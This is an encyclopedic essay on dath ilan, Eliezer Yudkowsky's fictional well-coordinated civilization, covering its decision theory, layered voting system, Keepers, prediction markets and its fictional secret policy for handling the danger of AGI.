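# Dath ilan and fiction about a civilization competent enough to handle AGI

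## What dath ilan is and where it was written

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth invented by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He introduced it in a 2014 April Fools' Day post and has since used it in several very long stories. Its people have roughly our technology, or slightly less, but are far better than we are at coordination, which means acting together to reach an outcome each prefers to what they would get by acting separately.

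Yudkowsky divides his website between human rationality and artificial intelligence. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his work on a runaway "intelligence explosion" influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Discussions of dath ilan often use terms from that work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far outperform the best human minds at practically everything. The "explosion" is the idea that AI could advance quickly from AGI to superintelligence, since an AGI could take over the work of improving AI. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what its makers intend. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently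 ruin humanity's prospects, and Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned superintelligence is the biggest one.

### The premise

Dath ilan is a fictional world where the average person is like Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the entry on dath ilan at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, an ordinary dath ilani brought to Earth as a child would grow up reading about causal decision theory and invent timeless decision theory instead.

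Under causal decision theory, you pick whichever action causes the best result. The essay *Review Planecrash*, a long discussion of the biggest dath ilan story, uses a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker to show what Yudkowsky dislikes about this theory. A selfish man is stranded in the desert without his wallet. A driver who can always spot a lie offers him a lift to town in return for $10 on arrival. Once the man is in town, paying gets him nothing, so under causal decision theory he should keep the money. The driver can see that he would keep it, and leaves him to die. Under Yudkowsky's alternatives (timeless decision theory, and later functional decision theory, which he developed with Nate Soares), the man asks which general way of deciding would serve him best, given that the driver can tell how he decides. He does best with one that leads him to pay, so the driver rescues him and he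 pays. In dath ilan this is what "decision theory" means, and everyone learns it in school along with probability and the rest of Yudkowsky's rationality material.

About a billion people live in dath ilan, in a single world society they call Civilization. One top-level government, Governance, sits over many cities that run their own affairs in different ways. The Keepers, an order with much harsher training in rationality than the public gets, act as a counterweight to Governance. Taxes fall on land value, marketing and status goods, but not on income. Electric cars drive themselves through tunnels.

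Dath ilan cryonically preserves almost everyone who dies, storing them at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. One character estimates that about a hundred people a year miss out. A murderer who wants the victim preserved can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, a government service whose staff take the head away for freezing and swear not to report it. The court may not consider whether the head is missing, so making the call does not hurt the killer's case. In much of the world-building, Yudkowsky takes something that people in dath ilan care about, looks for an incentive that works against it, and writes a rule to remove that incentive.

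### From the confession to the question-and-answer session

In the 2014 post *My April Fools Day Confession*, Yudkowsky claimed to be an unremarkable man from dath ilan who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, with Yudkowsky's memories added to his own. He said that none of his ideas were original and that he had learned them in dath ilan, where they were common knowledge.

The joke involved AI from the beginning. The narrator recalls that nobody in dath ilan talked about existential risk and that computing there had stalled about ten years before he left, and he concludes that serious people had arranged both.

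Yudkowsky later made two major changes to the backstory. The man in the confession is average and has only learned the ideas, but under the revised premise the average person could have come up with them unaided, which is a much stronger assumption about the population. In the later stories, dath ilan has also hidden its entire history from its present inhabitants, and has locked away its old books and mothballed its old cities. Yudkowsky and Ravid point out in *Dath Ilan*, an entry on the community site LessWrong, that the confession contains nothing of the kind. The silence about AI is therefore an older idea than the hidden history. Yudkowsky and Ravid add that the hidden history is useful for storytelling, because a dath ilani who lands in a worse-run world has almost no idea what a badly coordinated society looks like and has to learn from experience.

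On April 1, 2021, Yudkowsky returned to the joke and took questions on Facebook as a visitor from a parallel Earth. Ben Pace copied the exchange to LessWrong with his permission. The confession had been a monologue, but this time strangers chose the questions, so the answers filled in a lot of daily life and social policy. When somebody asked what the parallel Earth's biggest problem was, Yudkowsky, in character, guessed AGI, because nobody had ever mentioned it and his general education had left him oddly well prepared to think about it. He also said that respectable fantasy novels in dath ilan start the hero off at a disadvantage and make him reform some awful place, which is a fair description of the dath ilan stories themselves.

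### Glowfic

Most of those stories are glowfic, a form in which two or more writers write a story as a forum thread, each posting for their own characters. *Clover's newbie-friendly reading list* describes it as a cross between text role-play and a coauthored story. The writers Alicorn and Kappa started it on the blogging site Dreamwidth, and it now has its own website.

Each post has a picture of the character beside it, along with a small box showing the character's name, the author's username, and sometimes a tag. The picture changes with the character's mood, and occasionally a post is only a picture. Yudkowsky posts as "Iarwain".

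Glowfic writers improvise a good deal. When Iarwain posted on LessWrong to announce the longest story, readers explained that both authors had started with existing settings and added to them as scenes required. Yudkowsky sometimes asked on Twitter for the best way to do something and used the answers as inspiration for dath ilan. He and his coauthor also rolled dice at a few points.

This format is great fun for writers but hard on readers. One commenter on *Review Planecrash*, who had spent 16 months podcasting about a different web novel of 1.6 million words, gave up on *Planecrash* after 200,000. The commenter complained about its density, saying that the format rewards the author for producing any words at all, while readers want something to happen. The format also means that no single text explains how dath ilan works. The details are scattered across threads that few people finish,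 and many readers know the world mainly from wiki entries and collections of quotations.

### The stories

Two threads by Yudkowsky and Alicorn follow Thellim, a dath ilani woman who turns up in other worlds. In the unfinished *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court*, she arrives in Velgarth, the magical world of Mercedes Lackey's Valdemar novels. In *but hurting people is wrong*, she arrives in a setting called Eclipse. In both, a competent, decent person meets a society that works much worse than her own, and the reader learns from her bafflement what she took for granted at home. The Glowfic Wiki, a fan reference site, still recommends the opening of the first thread as optional background for what came next.

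*Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, came next, written by Yudkowsky and a writer known as lintamande. Its hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in a country ruled by Hell in Golarion, the world of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Lintamande had already written many stories about Golarion. The thread was still running in April 2022. Yudkowsky announced that year that it had passed a million words, about the length of all seven Harry Potter books, and it ended at about 1.8 million. Alongside the plot, it contains lectures on logic, probability and utility, and long stretches in which Keltham explains his home to people who have never seen anything like it. These digressions contain the fullest account of dath ilan's institutions, including a voting system with several layers of delegates. *Review Planecrash* discusses the politics at length and then notes that none of it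 matters to the plot.

The shorter pieces are mostly about Merrin, a medical worker. In *a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court*, Yudkowsky and a writer called Swimmer963 put her in the same hellish country. Swimmer963 alone wrote *to face the death you're never that far from*, which stays inside dath ilan and follows the intensive care of one nearly drowned man, hour by hour, for about ten days. The wiki lists it with warnings that its dath ilan is "dubiously canonical" and that a frank picture of nursing there amounts to constant veiled complaint about nursing on Earth. The wiki editors leave another short piece, *Lies Told To Children*, untagged to avoid spoiling it.

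### How seriously to take it

Dath ilan warrants a reference work because people who worry about AI argue from it. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, collected the passages that bear on AI and gave a reason to treat them as more than background detail. Yudkowsky writes what fans call rational fiction, and Kwa takes this to mean that most of what happens in dath ilan is what Yudkowsky thinks would happen, given the premise. In at least one case that Kwa had checked, Yudkowsky confirmed that a very confident forecast about the far future, quoted by a character, reflects his own view of how likely such a world would be to solve alignment.

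One of Kwa's readers objected that an idea from fiction may be worth trying in reality, but that hearing it worked in the fiction adds almost nothing. Another cited Yudkowsky's own advice against generalizing from fictional evidence. Kwa replied that the quoted passages were perhaps 70 percent careful illustration of what good coordination can do and 30 percent irrelevant world-building. But Kwa also conceded that the exercise was like asking Yudkowsky for a plausible world in which humanity solves alignment, being told there isn't one, and getting an implausible one instead. Kwa thought the part worth keeping was something like "with infinite coordination capacity we could probably solve alignment", and ended up finding the material less useful than before.

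The skeptics are right about outcomes, because Yudkowsky decides whether a plan works in dath ilan, so its success there is evidence only of his opinion. Readers can check the reasoning in the stories, but often there isn't any. After the 2021 session, one reader complained that Yudkowsky kept answering "how do you avoid this problem?" with some version of "we're good at economics, so it doesn't come up". *Project Lawful* explains more, at least in places. Keltham says how many voters each layer of delegates may represent and what goes wrong with simpler schemes, so anyone who knows about elections can disagree with him.

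Another, more modest reason to read the stories is to find out what Yudkowsky thinks. *Review Planecrash* treats *Project Lawful* as the most explicit statement of his philosophy. It finds the picture of dath ilan very coherent overall, but considers the philosophy closer to a theory in macroeconomics than to one in physics. A commenter on GreaterWrong's *Dath Ilan* page objected that so much fiction made a supposedly research-minded community confusing to outsiders. Someone replied that a logician wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, and nobody needs to follow the book to understand his logic.

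The passages about AI are the hardest to check, because most of them come from people who don't know the secret. The narrator of the confession is guessing from what nobody talked about. One later character admits not knowing why the Keepers oppose teaching children more computer science. Keltham wonders whether the hidden past included gods. The main exception in Kwa's collection is a scene where the highest Keeper tells the world's legislators that several major technologies must slow down or stop. Even there she withholds her reasons, because explaining them would itself be a risk.

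## How dath ilan makes decisions together

The Keeper and the legislators in that scene belong to a system of government that Keltham explains at length in *Project Lawful*. Dath ilani children learn it through a thought experiment. They imagine a crowd of educated people on an empty plain, with no institutions, and work out what those people would set up and why. Everyone on the plain already knows decision theory, and they first need it to grow food.

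Suppose you and your neighbor each grow 10 sacks of grain, and either of you can raid the other's field at night. A raider carries off 4 sacks and tramples another 2, so the victim loses 6. You would end up with these amounts:

| | She holds back | She raids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You hold back** | You 10, she 10 | You 4, she 14 |
| **You raid** | You 14, she 4 | You 8, she 8 |

Whatever your neighbor does, you get 4 more sacks by raiding, and the same goes for her. But if you both raid, you each finish with 8 sacks instead of the 10 you would have had if neither of you did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Coordination here means that you both hold back despite the temptation to raid.

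Under causal decision theory you should raid, because nothing you do tonight changes what your neighbor does. To a dath ilani, your choice is the result of how you reason. If your neighbor reasons the same way about the same problem, she will reach the same answer, so the two outcomes in which you act differently can't happen. You get 10 sacks if you both hold back and 8 if you both raid, so you hold back.

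Parfit's hitchhiker works the same way, except that the driver predicts the man's decision instead of reasoning as he does. The man can't keep his money after the driver has foreseen that he will pay.

The argument depends on how likely the two people are to reason alike. Suppose your neighbor either reasons as you do or will act the same way whatever you choose. By holding back, you gain 2 sacks in the first case and lose 4 in the second, so you come out ahead on average only if the chance that she reasons like you is above two-thirds. That chance could plausibly be high enough for two strangers in dath ilan, where everyone has learned the same theory and knows that everyone else has too, but it might not be for two strangers elsewhere.

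### From farms to a government

Even dath ilan doesn't rely on decision theory alone. In *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, a thread in *Project Lawful*, Keltham explains the next steps to a class in Golarion. The farmers agree that whoever owns a field owns what grows there, so people who work harder eat better and nobody has to monitor anyone's effort. Contracts let them trade land for food. A few people will still steal, so the farmers pay for police who are strong enough to beat any single thief but not all the farmers together.

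As a child, Keltham thought it would be fair for a clever trader called Elzbeth to own all the land in the world if she acquired it through voluntary deals. An adult pointed out that children born afterward would have no reason to keep respecting her ownership, because they would get nothing in return. Dath ilan therefore charges rent on unimproved land and treats everyone as born with a share of the proceeds. Governance spends the money on shared services such as oversight of the police, elections and emergency cryonics. When young Keltham demanded his share in cash, the adults gave him an illustrated children's edition of the public accounts. He read 22 pages before running off to play, which put him in the 97th percentile for his age.

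Individuals and cities make nearly all decisions for themselves. A few rules apply everywhere, such as the ban on forcing children to work, but dath ilani are wary of adding many more. Their language has a marker for the names of agents, such as people, and they deliberately leave it off the name "dath ilan". In one poll, 98 percent of respondents opposed putting it back.

### One vote on its way up

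Somebody still has to set the rules that apply everywhere. Keltham says that cities in dath ilan have tried direct voting and ordinary elections, and that both work with fifty people but fail with ten thousand. His explanation, which doesn't depend on these fictional trials, is that people don't have enough time to study every question or to find out which of many strangers deserves their vote. Deferring to experts doesn't solve this, because the experts are strangers too.

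Each citizen gives her vote to a Delegate who has time to talk with her. Delegates pass their votes on to Electors, Electors to Representatives, and Representatives to the Nine Legislators at the top. The last column below shows one vote's path upward. People can vote from thirteen, or earlier if they pass certain tests, so the example assumes that 840 million of dath ilan's billion people are voters. The group sizes and the total of about a thousand Representatives are also illustrative.

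| Layer | Citizens' votes behind each person | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate | 50 to 200 | 120 |
| Elector | 4,000 to 25,000 | 12,000, from 100 Delegates |
| Representative | 300,000 to 3,000,000 | 840,000, from 70 Electors |
| Legislator | The nine candidates with the most votes | About 93 million, from 111 Representatives |

Suppose this citizen thinks a worldwide regulation is making medicine too expensive. She complains to her Delegate, who probably does the job part-time. If thirty of the Delegate's 120 voters say the same thing, the Delegate will likely bring it up with the Elector, a well-paid professional who has time for long conversations with Delegates but hardly any for ordinary voters. An Elector who hears it from enough Delegates can take it to a Representative. Most people couldn't name a Representative, though they would be impressed to meet one.

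Her vote is still only one in 93 million by the time it reaches a Legislator, so the layers don't give her more power than a direct vote would. They do give her someone in the lowest layer who knows her and would notice losing her vote. Keltham grants that, in theory, she could think of her vote as moving together with the votes of everyone who reasons as she does, like the farmer's choice above, but he says people need more than that to feel they have any control.

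Two rules limit how much power one person can accumulate. A Delegate with more than 200 votes gains less and less from each extra one, so new voters have a reason to pick somebody less busy. A Legislator's vote is weighted by the number of voters they represent, but votes beyond twice the median Legislator's total also count for less and less. If the median is 80 million votes, a Legislator with 200 million gets full value for the first 160 million and less for the rest. Keltham doesn't say how steeply the value falls.

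Everyone below the Legislators names three people for the next layer up, in order of preference. If the first doesn't yet have enough support to serve, the vote goes to the next name until the first qualifies. This lets people support a newcomer without wasting their vote. Voters can remove a name at any time, but must wait 60 days to add one or change the order. An official who betrays supporters can therefore lose them immediately, but the wait prevents a charismatic stranger from taking over the government overnight. It also makes it harder to bully an official by threatening to switch over a single decision.

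A Delegate can never become an Elector, an Elector can never become a Representative, and a Representative can never become a Legislator. Otherwise the people at each level could reward obedient subordinates with promotion, and those subordinates would start working for the people above them instead of the people who chose them.

Our citizen can drop her Delegate today, but she can't easily punish a Legislator, because an Elector and a Representative stand between her Delegate and the Legislators. If her Representative likes a Legislator she can't stand, she has to persuade her Delegate to press the Elector, who then has to press the Representative. Dath ilan would need people at every step to pass complaints along honestly, which the ban on promotion encourages but can't guarantee.

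Keltham says there are roughly a thousand Representatives, but the emergency assembly quoted in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* has 324. With 840 million voters, 324 Representatives would average about 2.6 million votes each instead of 840,000. Both figures fit the range Keltham gives. The assembly took place a few generations before Thellim's time, so the number could have changed, but nobody in the stories explains the difference.

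### Rules with owners and bets on policy

The Nine Legislators pass worldwide regulations and appoint the rest of Governance, including the Chief Executive and the five judges of the highest court. A Legislator must read each regulation aloud and take personal responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the regulation lapses. Many Legislators serve a whole term without adding a rule because they spend their time repairing existing ones.

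The executive branch follows the same principle, which Keltham calls Sole Accountability. If three people share responsibility for something, each may assume that another is handling it. Voting doesn't solve the problem, he says, because nobody is in charge of deciding when to stop arguing and vote. In dath ilan, one named person makes each significant decision, and that person's manager reviews it. If a rule gives an absurd result, an official can raise an exception with the rule's owner, who can change it.

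The Nine are a committee, which Keltham accepts partly because they debate laws and don't run projects, and partly because dath ilani don't want a government that is too effective.

Governance often uses prediction markets to choose between policies. In these markets, people trade bets on future events, and the prices serve as probability estimates. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 70 cents, traders think the event is about 70 percent likely. Suppose Governance wants more ten-year-olds to understand probability and is considering a new curriculum. It could open one market on whether they will reach a certain standard if schools adopt the curriculum, and another on whether they will if schools don't. If the prices are 60 cents and 45 cents, traders expect the curriculum to help.

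One official is responsible for choosing the right question for the market, and another for following the answer or objecting if it looks strange. Both jobs matter because traders in the example are betting on one test standard, and a curriculum could raise scores on that test while making children hate mathematics.

### Rehearsing the overthrow

Once a year dath ilan holds the Oops It's Time To Overthrow The Government Festival. In some years people practice defeating the Hypothetical Corrupted Governance Military. In others the soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and the public has to set up a working government by the end of the day without trusting the computer network or any existing politician.

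The festivals are meant to make revolution cheaper by letting people practice it. Keltham says that replacing the government would cost around 5 percent of a year's economic output, or about twenty days' income for everyone. If a government wasted 1 percent of output a year, overthrowing it would take five years to pay for itself. If practice halved the cost, that would fall to two and a half years, and a government that knew this would have less room to misbehave. The festivals also give people a better estimate of what a real overthrow would cost.

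The thought experiment about the empty plain also helps citizens judge their government by comparing it with how well they could do by starting over. *David Udell's Shortform* quotes a passage from *Project Lawful* about a dath ilani city whose people wake up one day believing that they have always had a pharaoh, who can order any woman to his bed. The speaker says that within an hour someone would ask why they had a pharaoh at all, and he would be gone. They would also realize that somebody had altered their memories, because a past in which they put up with him would make no sense.

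Removing the pharaoh takes courage, but each person also has to expect that others will act, or the first to rebel will face the pharaoh's guards alone. Dath ilani can expect this because they have all had the same schooling and practiced together. Keltham adds that under a real tyranny they would wait for some obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse, and all rise up at once.

An annual rehearsal for removing the government is also a warning to the people running it, and the underlying theory has a problem with warnings. Yudkowsky thinks that a rational agent should ignore threats, so that nobody gains by making them, but should also commit to deterring attacks. L Rudolf L, a reviewer of *Project Lawful*, points out that one side's deterrent is often the other side's threat. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration promised massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviets took West Berlin. L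 Rudolf L asks what mathematics would have let the Americans prove that this was a deterrent, when the Soviets were supposed to ignore all threats. He suspects that nobody has worked this out, though he calls his impression uninformed, and he says the story never gives the answer.

Overthrowing a bad government is an easier case than Berlin. People who would be better off starting again have a reason to do it whether or not the warning changes anyone's behavior. Retaliating after the fall of Berlin would have been ruinous for the Americans too, so the promise to retaliate was useful mainly for its effect on the Soviets. But this difference only helps when everyone agrees that the government has become worse than the alternative. Officials who honestly think they are governing well may see the same uprising as extortion by a faction, and the theory as Yudkowsky presents it includes no way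 to settle that disagreement.

### Who checks the Keepers?

The Keepers are meant to be the people who can be trusted when nobody else can, and some dath ilani go to them first. Yudkowsky and Ravid mention that dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before telling the government.

The Keepers also protect the head of the military, who answers to the Chief Executive and to a Keeper bound by oath. The Keeper can stop anyone from firing or demoting the head of the military, or cutting their pay, even if the Chief Executive and the legislature both want to. So if they ordered the army to crush all resistance, its head could refuse and keep the job. A Keeper who used this power would cause a political crisis, but dath ilani trust Keepers to use it anyway, because Keepers do what they say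 they will.

That trust rests on training that outsiders can't assess, so an ordinary citizen can't tell whether a Keeper is wiser than she is or just better at persuading her. Keltham knows this and brings up "talk-control", the possibility that Keepers can control people just by talking to them. He admits that the Keeper assigned to the military could be using it to run the army. But he sees no point in worrying about that post, because Keepers with such a skill could use it from anywhere, and a real conspiracy would probably hide its Keeper instead of giving that person an official position.

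*Project Lawful* does describe some checks on power. In *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, Keltham says dath ilan spends more on making sure the public can defeat the military than on the military itself, if you count the festivals. Dath ilan designs its military to resist corrupt Keepers, and tries to make it hard for the two groups to trust each other enough to seize power together. An order of Meta-Keepers exists only to watch the Keepers.

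These look like sensible precautions against an armed takeover. The head of the military depends on a Keeper for protection, but that Keeper can only block a dismissal and cannot give orders. Keltham still isn't sure that the public could defeat the military and the Keepers if the two joined forces. He says that dath ilan uses complicated safeguards because it has no simple ones, and that nobody is happy about it.

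The Meta-Keepers are harder to assess, and Keltham isn't sure how useful they would be in practice. A Keeper might be able to fool them if they haven't had the Keepers' training, but if they have, citizens have to trust them for the same unverifiable reasons they trust the Keepers.

None of this would do much about Keepers who never use force but give bad advice. They can trade in the prediction markets, and they sometimes bet against a policy without explaining why. In a passage quoted in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, Keltham recalls that they bet against the plan for teaching children more computer science, saying only that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. He says that what the Keepers bet against mostly doesn't happen, and that corrupt Keepers could steer all of Civilization this way.

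Forecasters in a market normally lose money when they are wrong, but Keepers who bet against a policy may not. Organizers of policy markets usually refund the bets on any policy that nobody adopts, since there is no result to settle them with. If dath ilan does the same, Keepers who bet against a good policy and get it dropped lose nothing, and nobody finds out that they were wrong. Citizens could check the Keepers' record on questions that do get settled, but even if it showed that they forecast well, it wouldn't show that they are honest about the rest. A public list of their unexplained bets would at least let people look for a pattern, though Keltham says that compiling such a list wouldn't be especially helpful.

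He tried to check for himself by looking for signs of massive secret projects. He concluded that at most 2 percent of the economy could be hidden off the books, unless a great many people outside the government were helping to falsify data. He thought they might do that if they had a good reason. Dath ilan's work on AGI is an enormous secret, and his investigation didn't uncover it. The people keeping that secret mean well, but an outsider who found nothing would have been just as reassured if they didn't.

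In Brennan's *dark ilan*, a comic piece of fan fiction, a former cheese inspector named Vellam has already worked out the secret about AGI and gone to live with the researchers. When he starts to suspect a second conspiracy, he takes his evidence to a Keeper. Brennan's Keepers swear never to lie but may mislead people with true statements, so Vellam listens for what she avoids saying and notices that she never tells him he is wrong. She ends up making him a Keeper. The story shows how a well-run conspiracy could survive good investigators by recruiting each one who succeeds, so that the public hears only from people who found nothing. It is Brennan's invention, though, and can't tell us how Yudkowsky's Keepers behave.

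When a student in Golarion asks Keltham how likely it is that Governance is secretly corrupt, he has trouble answering. He points out that dark conspirators probably wouldn't train the public to think for themselves and practice overthrowing the government. This is decent evidence against a brutal dictatorship, but weaker evidence against Keepers who steer Civilization through the markets, since people would see nothing to rebel against. He eventually guesses "maybe 2%". His students, who are helping their own government deceive him, think that is outrageously low.

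## What dath ilan does when it discovers the danger of AGI

The secret project that Keltham failed to find began a few generations before Thellim's time. Dath ilan's elected Representatives agreed to it without knowing what it was for.

### The emergency session

The highest Keeper called the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting. Soon afterward, she and the Nine summoned all 324 Representatives to a closed emergency session, where she spoke with the Nine standing beside her.

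She told the Representatives that the universe was harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization had to turn much of its effort "away from thriving, and toward surviving". She wanted to slow or stop work on several major technologies, and to enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anybody had ever considered allowing. She also wanted about a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, to pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security.

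She could have explained why, but that would have added a noticeable risk, because dath ilan had no way yet to stop the information from spreading. The Representatives had to approve the security measures before they could safely learn what the measures were for.

Nobody in the scene defines "smart people". If it means the top 1 percent of a billion people, the project would need a fifth of them, or 2 million. If it means the top 10 percent, the project would need 20 million, who would probably produce more than the 2 percent of output that Keltham thought anyone could easily hide.

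Nobody in the quoted scene names AGI either. Readers connect the scene to AGI because, as one of them recalled, another of the stories explicitly mentions a project to solve alignment and hold back computers until it succeeds. A different reader thought "existential risk" would be a better label for the danger. This reader argued that to catch one problem in advance, an organization has to work through all the others that look equally serious, so a society careful enough to catch AGI would also be slowing some biology. This fits the Keeper's request to restrict several technologies and the 2014 confession, whose narrator noticed that people in dath ilan never talked about nanotechnology or superviruses.

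The Representatives had some reason for confidence, since they had chosen the Nine themselves, and the Nine had presumably heard the reasons and now supported her. Legislatures on Earth do something similar when a small committee hears classified evidence on behalf of the other members. But all nine had heard the case from the same Keeper, and Keltham suspects that Keepers might be able to control people by talking to them. If they can, the support of nine Legislators is not much more reassuring than the support of one.

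Ordinary voters had even less information. A citizen can't complain to her Delegate about a policy she has never heard of, or rise up against it.

### The Keeper's death

After the session, the highest Keeper killed herself and destroyed her brain, so that nobody could revive her. The Representatives then took her proposal more seriously and adopted it.

According to dath ilan's own principles, her death shouldn't have helped her proposal. If leaders could get a hearing by dying, some would have to die to be heard, and eventually only suicidal people would become leaders. The sensible response is to ignore such a death when judging the proposal, and a sensible leader who predicts that response has no reason to kill herself. Yudkowsky's advice to ignore threats rests on much the same reasoning.

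One of Kwa's readers was baffled that the Representatives, the second-highest elected body in dath ilan, went ahead anyway. They seemed to be breaking a rule that every child there learns at least in outline, and the reader found nothing in the story to explain why the rule didn't apply.

Another reader suggested a way to resolve this. The narration warns that agreeing to the proposal would create bad incentives "in the world that was most probably the case", which allows for a less likely world where the danger is so great that the incentives matter less. Dath ilani are also extremely confident that Keepers are sane, and it would have been insane for this Keeper to destroy her own brain if things were normal. The Representatives could keep believing she was sane only if they concluded that things were very bad.

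This reasoning can produce a large change of mind. Suppose the Representatives initially see a 10 percent chance that the danger is as bad as she says. They also think a highest Keeper would do this 1 time in 100 if the danger were that bad, but only 1 time in 10,000 if it weren't. After her death, they should be about 92 percent confident that she was right. If they are less sure of Keepers' sanity and put the second figure at 1 in 1,000, their confidence should be about 53 percent.

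But a Keeper can do this calculation too. If she knows her death will persuade the Representatives, she has the same reason to die whether she is right about the danger or sincerely mistaken. Her death is good evidence that she believed what she said, but only weak evidence that she was right.

Her sincerity was still worth establishing, because someone who wanted to take over the world might well ask for universal surveillance and a hidden workforce of millions. Her death meant she couldn't hold power herself, so the Representatives could rule out personal ambition, although she might have died to put her allies in power.

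Under Yudkowsky's decision theory, the Representatives should ask which general rule would serve dath ilan best. They could make a narrow exception for the highest Keeper when she warns of extinction and can't safely explain why. With a billion lives at stake, even a tiny improvement in the odds of survival would justify losing one more leader. A false alarm would do far more harm, since it could tie up a fifth of the ablest people for generations.

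That exception is defensible if nothing else would have worked, but she seems to have had less drastic options. She could have explained the danger to a few Representatives who agreed to stay in isolation, or asked for temporary measures until it was safe to tell the rest. The suggested resolution explains the Representatives' decision, but not why she had to die to get it.

### What the policy consists of

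The evidence for dath ilan's AGI policy is scattered across several texts, and much of it comes from people guessing about their own government.

| Measure | Where it appears | How the speaker knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing or stopping several technologies | Emergency session | The highest Keeper asks for it |
| Pervasive electronic surveillance | Emergency session | The highest Keeper asks for it |
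| A secret project with a fifth of the world's smart people | Emergency session | The highest Keeper asks for it |
| Slower progress in computing | 2014 confession and 2021 questions | Yudkowsky, in character, infers it |
| Public silence about AGI | 2014 confession and 2021 questions | Yudkowsky, in character, infers it |
| Teaching the relevant theory without mentioning AI | 2014 confession and 2021 questions | Yudkowsky, in character, infers it |
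| No harder push on computer science for children | *Project Lawful* | Keltham sees the Keepers bet against it |

After seeing our computers, the narrator of the confession was reasonably certain that dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had thought it wise. Dath ilan still uses computers, since it has self-driving cars.

Brennan makes fun of this in *dark ilan*. Vellam, the former cheese inspector, points out that his society openly uses machine learning for driving and for trading in prediction markets, which should strongly hint that thinking machines are possible. A Keeper replies that how fast computers are supposed to improve is the more dangerous information, because people who have only seen slow progress won't expect a thinking machine soon. This explanation is Brennan's, not Yudkowsky's, but it gives dath ilan a sensible reason to slow computing without banning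 it.

The teaching policy is more unusual. The narrator remembers a surprising amount of publicity about "reflective consistency" in decision theory, often with a prompt to imagine an agent that can modify itself. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would choose to keep it even when able to rewrite itself. Causal decision theory fails this test in Parfit's hitchhiker. If the stranded man could rewrite himself before the driver arrived, he would turn himself into someone who pays. An AI that can rewrite its own code might similarly replace its decision theory, so its designers would want to know whether the one they give it will last.

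The narrator guesses that dath ilan publicized this material so that as many people as possible would check the theory its AI developers were using.

In the 2021 question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky said that his education had also included a lot of "Orthogonality and Goodhart's Curse". Orthogonality is the idea that an agent can be very intelligent while pursuing almost any goal. Goodhart's curse is that when you search hard for the best option using an imperfect measure, you tend to pick one that the measure badly overrates. The top scorer out of a thousand job applicants, for example, is probably good at the job but was also lucky on the test. Both ideas matter for AI because a powerful system might search hard for ways to satisfy a goal that its makers had written down slightly wrong. Dath ilan's schools teach both ideas as lessons about hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction.

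This is a clever way to get outside criticism of secret work, because a mathematician who has never heard of AGI can still find a mistake in the theory behind it. It also gives the project recruits who need little training, as Yudkowsky's character found when he first heard about AGI.

But with this method, everyone else with that education could also understand the danger after one conversation. In *dark ilan*, one in ten people at the secret project, the Basement of the World, got there by working out the secret themselves. The method also covers only the parts of alignment that can be stated without computers, because outsiders can check a theorem about how agents make decisions but can't test a machine they don't know exists.

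The Great Screen, which hides dath ilan's history, may or may not be one of these measures. In *Thellim in Eclipse*, a thread by Alicorn and Yudkowsky, Thellim knows that dath ilan hid its history because of a "Past Infohazard", but not what the hazard was. When she learns that another world tolerates deceptive advertising, she wonders whether the same hazard is the cause. If so, she says, she feels much better about the extreme measures her own world took. Isabella, the local woman she is talking to, later tells her about the genocide of World War II and suspects that the Screen is hiding something similar, the murder of everyone who refused to go along.

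Thellim's reaction shows how much dath ilani will accept without an explanation. She has no evidence that the hazard is linked to what she has just seen, but she comes away supporting the concealment more. AGI would be an odd reason to hide all of history. Brennan's Vellam points out that if dath ilan just wanted to conceal how fast computers improve, it would need to hide only perhaps a century or two before their invention.

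### The 97 percent forecast

One number in the stories might indicate how well all this works. In *Project Lawful*, Keltham mentions that prediction markets give a 97 percent chance that dath ilan's cryonically preserved people will eventually be revived. He calls this a ridiculous level of confidence for something so far off. To justify it, the Keepers would have to be wrong in only about one of every thirty forecasts like this one.

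Keltham explains the price by pointing out that Keepers can trade in these markets. He supposes that they could protect the preserved in some way nobody else knows about. Dath ilan's plan for a limited emergency AI might be part of this, though he doesn't know of it. He also insists that the price already reflects whether revival is possible, whether Civilization survives, and whether the bodies stay safe.

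Kwa took this to mean that dath ilan has at least a 97 percent chance of solving alignment. The inference requires three assumptions:

1. The market price reflects what the Keepers know about AGI.
2. The Keepers are accurate when they are this confident.
3. Dath ilan will revive its preserved people only if it solves alignment.

If these are all true, dath ilan can't have revival without alignment, so alignment must be at least as likely as revival.

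Several readers objected that dath ilan might manage revival without AGI. It could decide never to build one and develop the necessary medicine slowly by other means. We can work out how much this would matter. Let *a* be the chance that dath ilan solves alignment, and *r* the chance that it revives people if it doesn't. Even if solving alignment guaranteed revival, the total chance of revival would be *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. Setting this equal to 0.97 gives the lowest possible chance of alignment:

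*a* = (0.97 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

| Chance of revival without alignment | Lowest chance of alignment |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 97% | 0% |

Kwa's conclusion holds up fairly well unless revival without alignment is very likely. One critic thought the forecast was compatible with a less than 1 percent chance of solving alignment, but dath ilan would then have to be about 97 percent sure of reviving people some other way. In Kwa's favor, another reader replied that nobody could be that confident about reviving something as complicated as the brain without assuming some strong form of AI.

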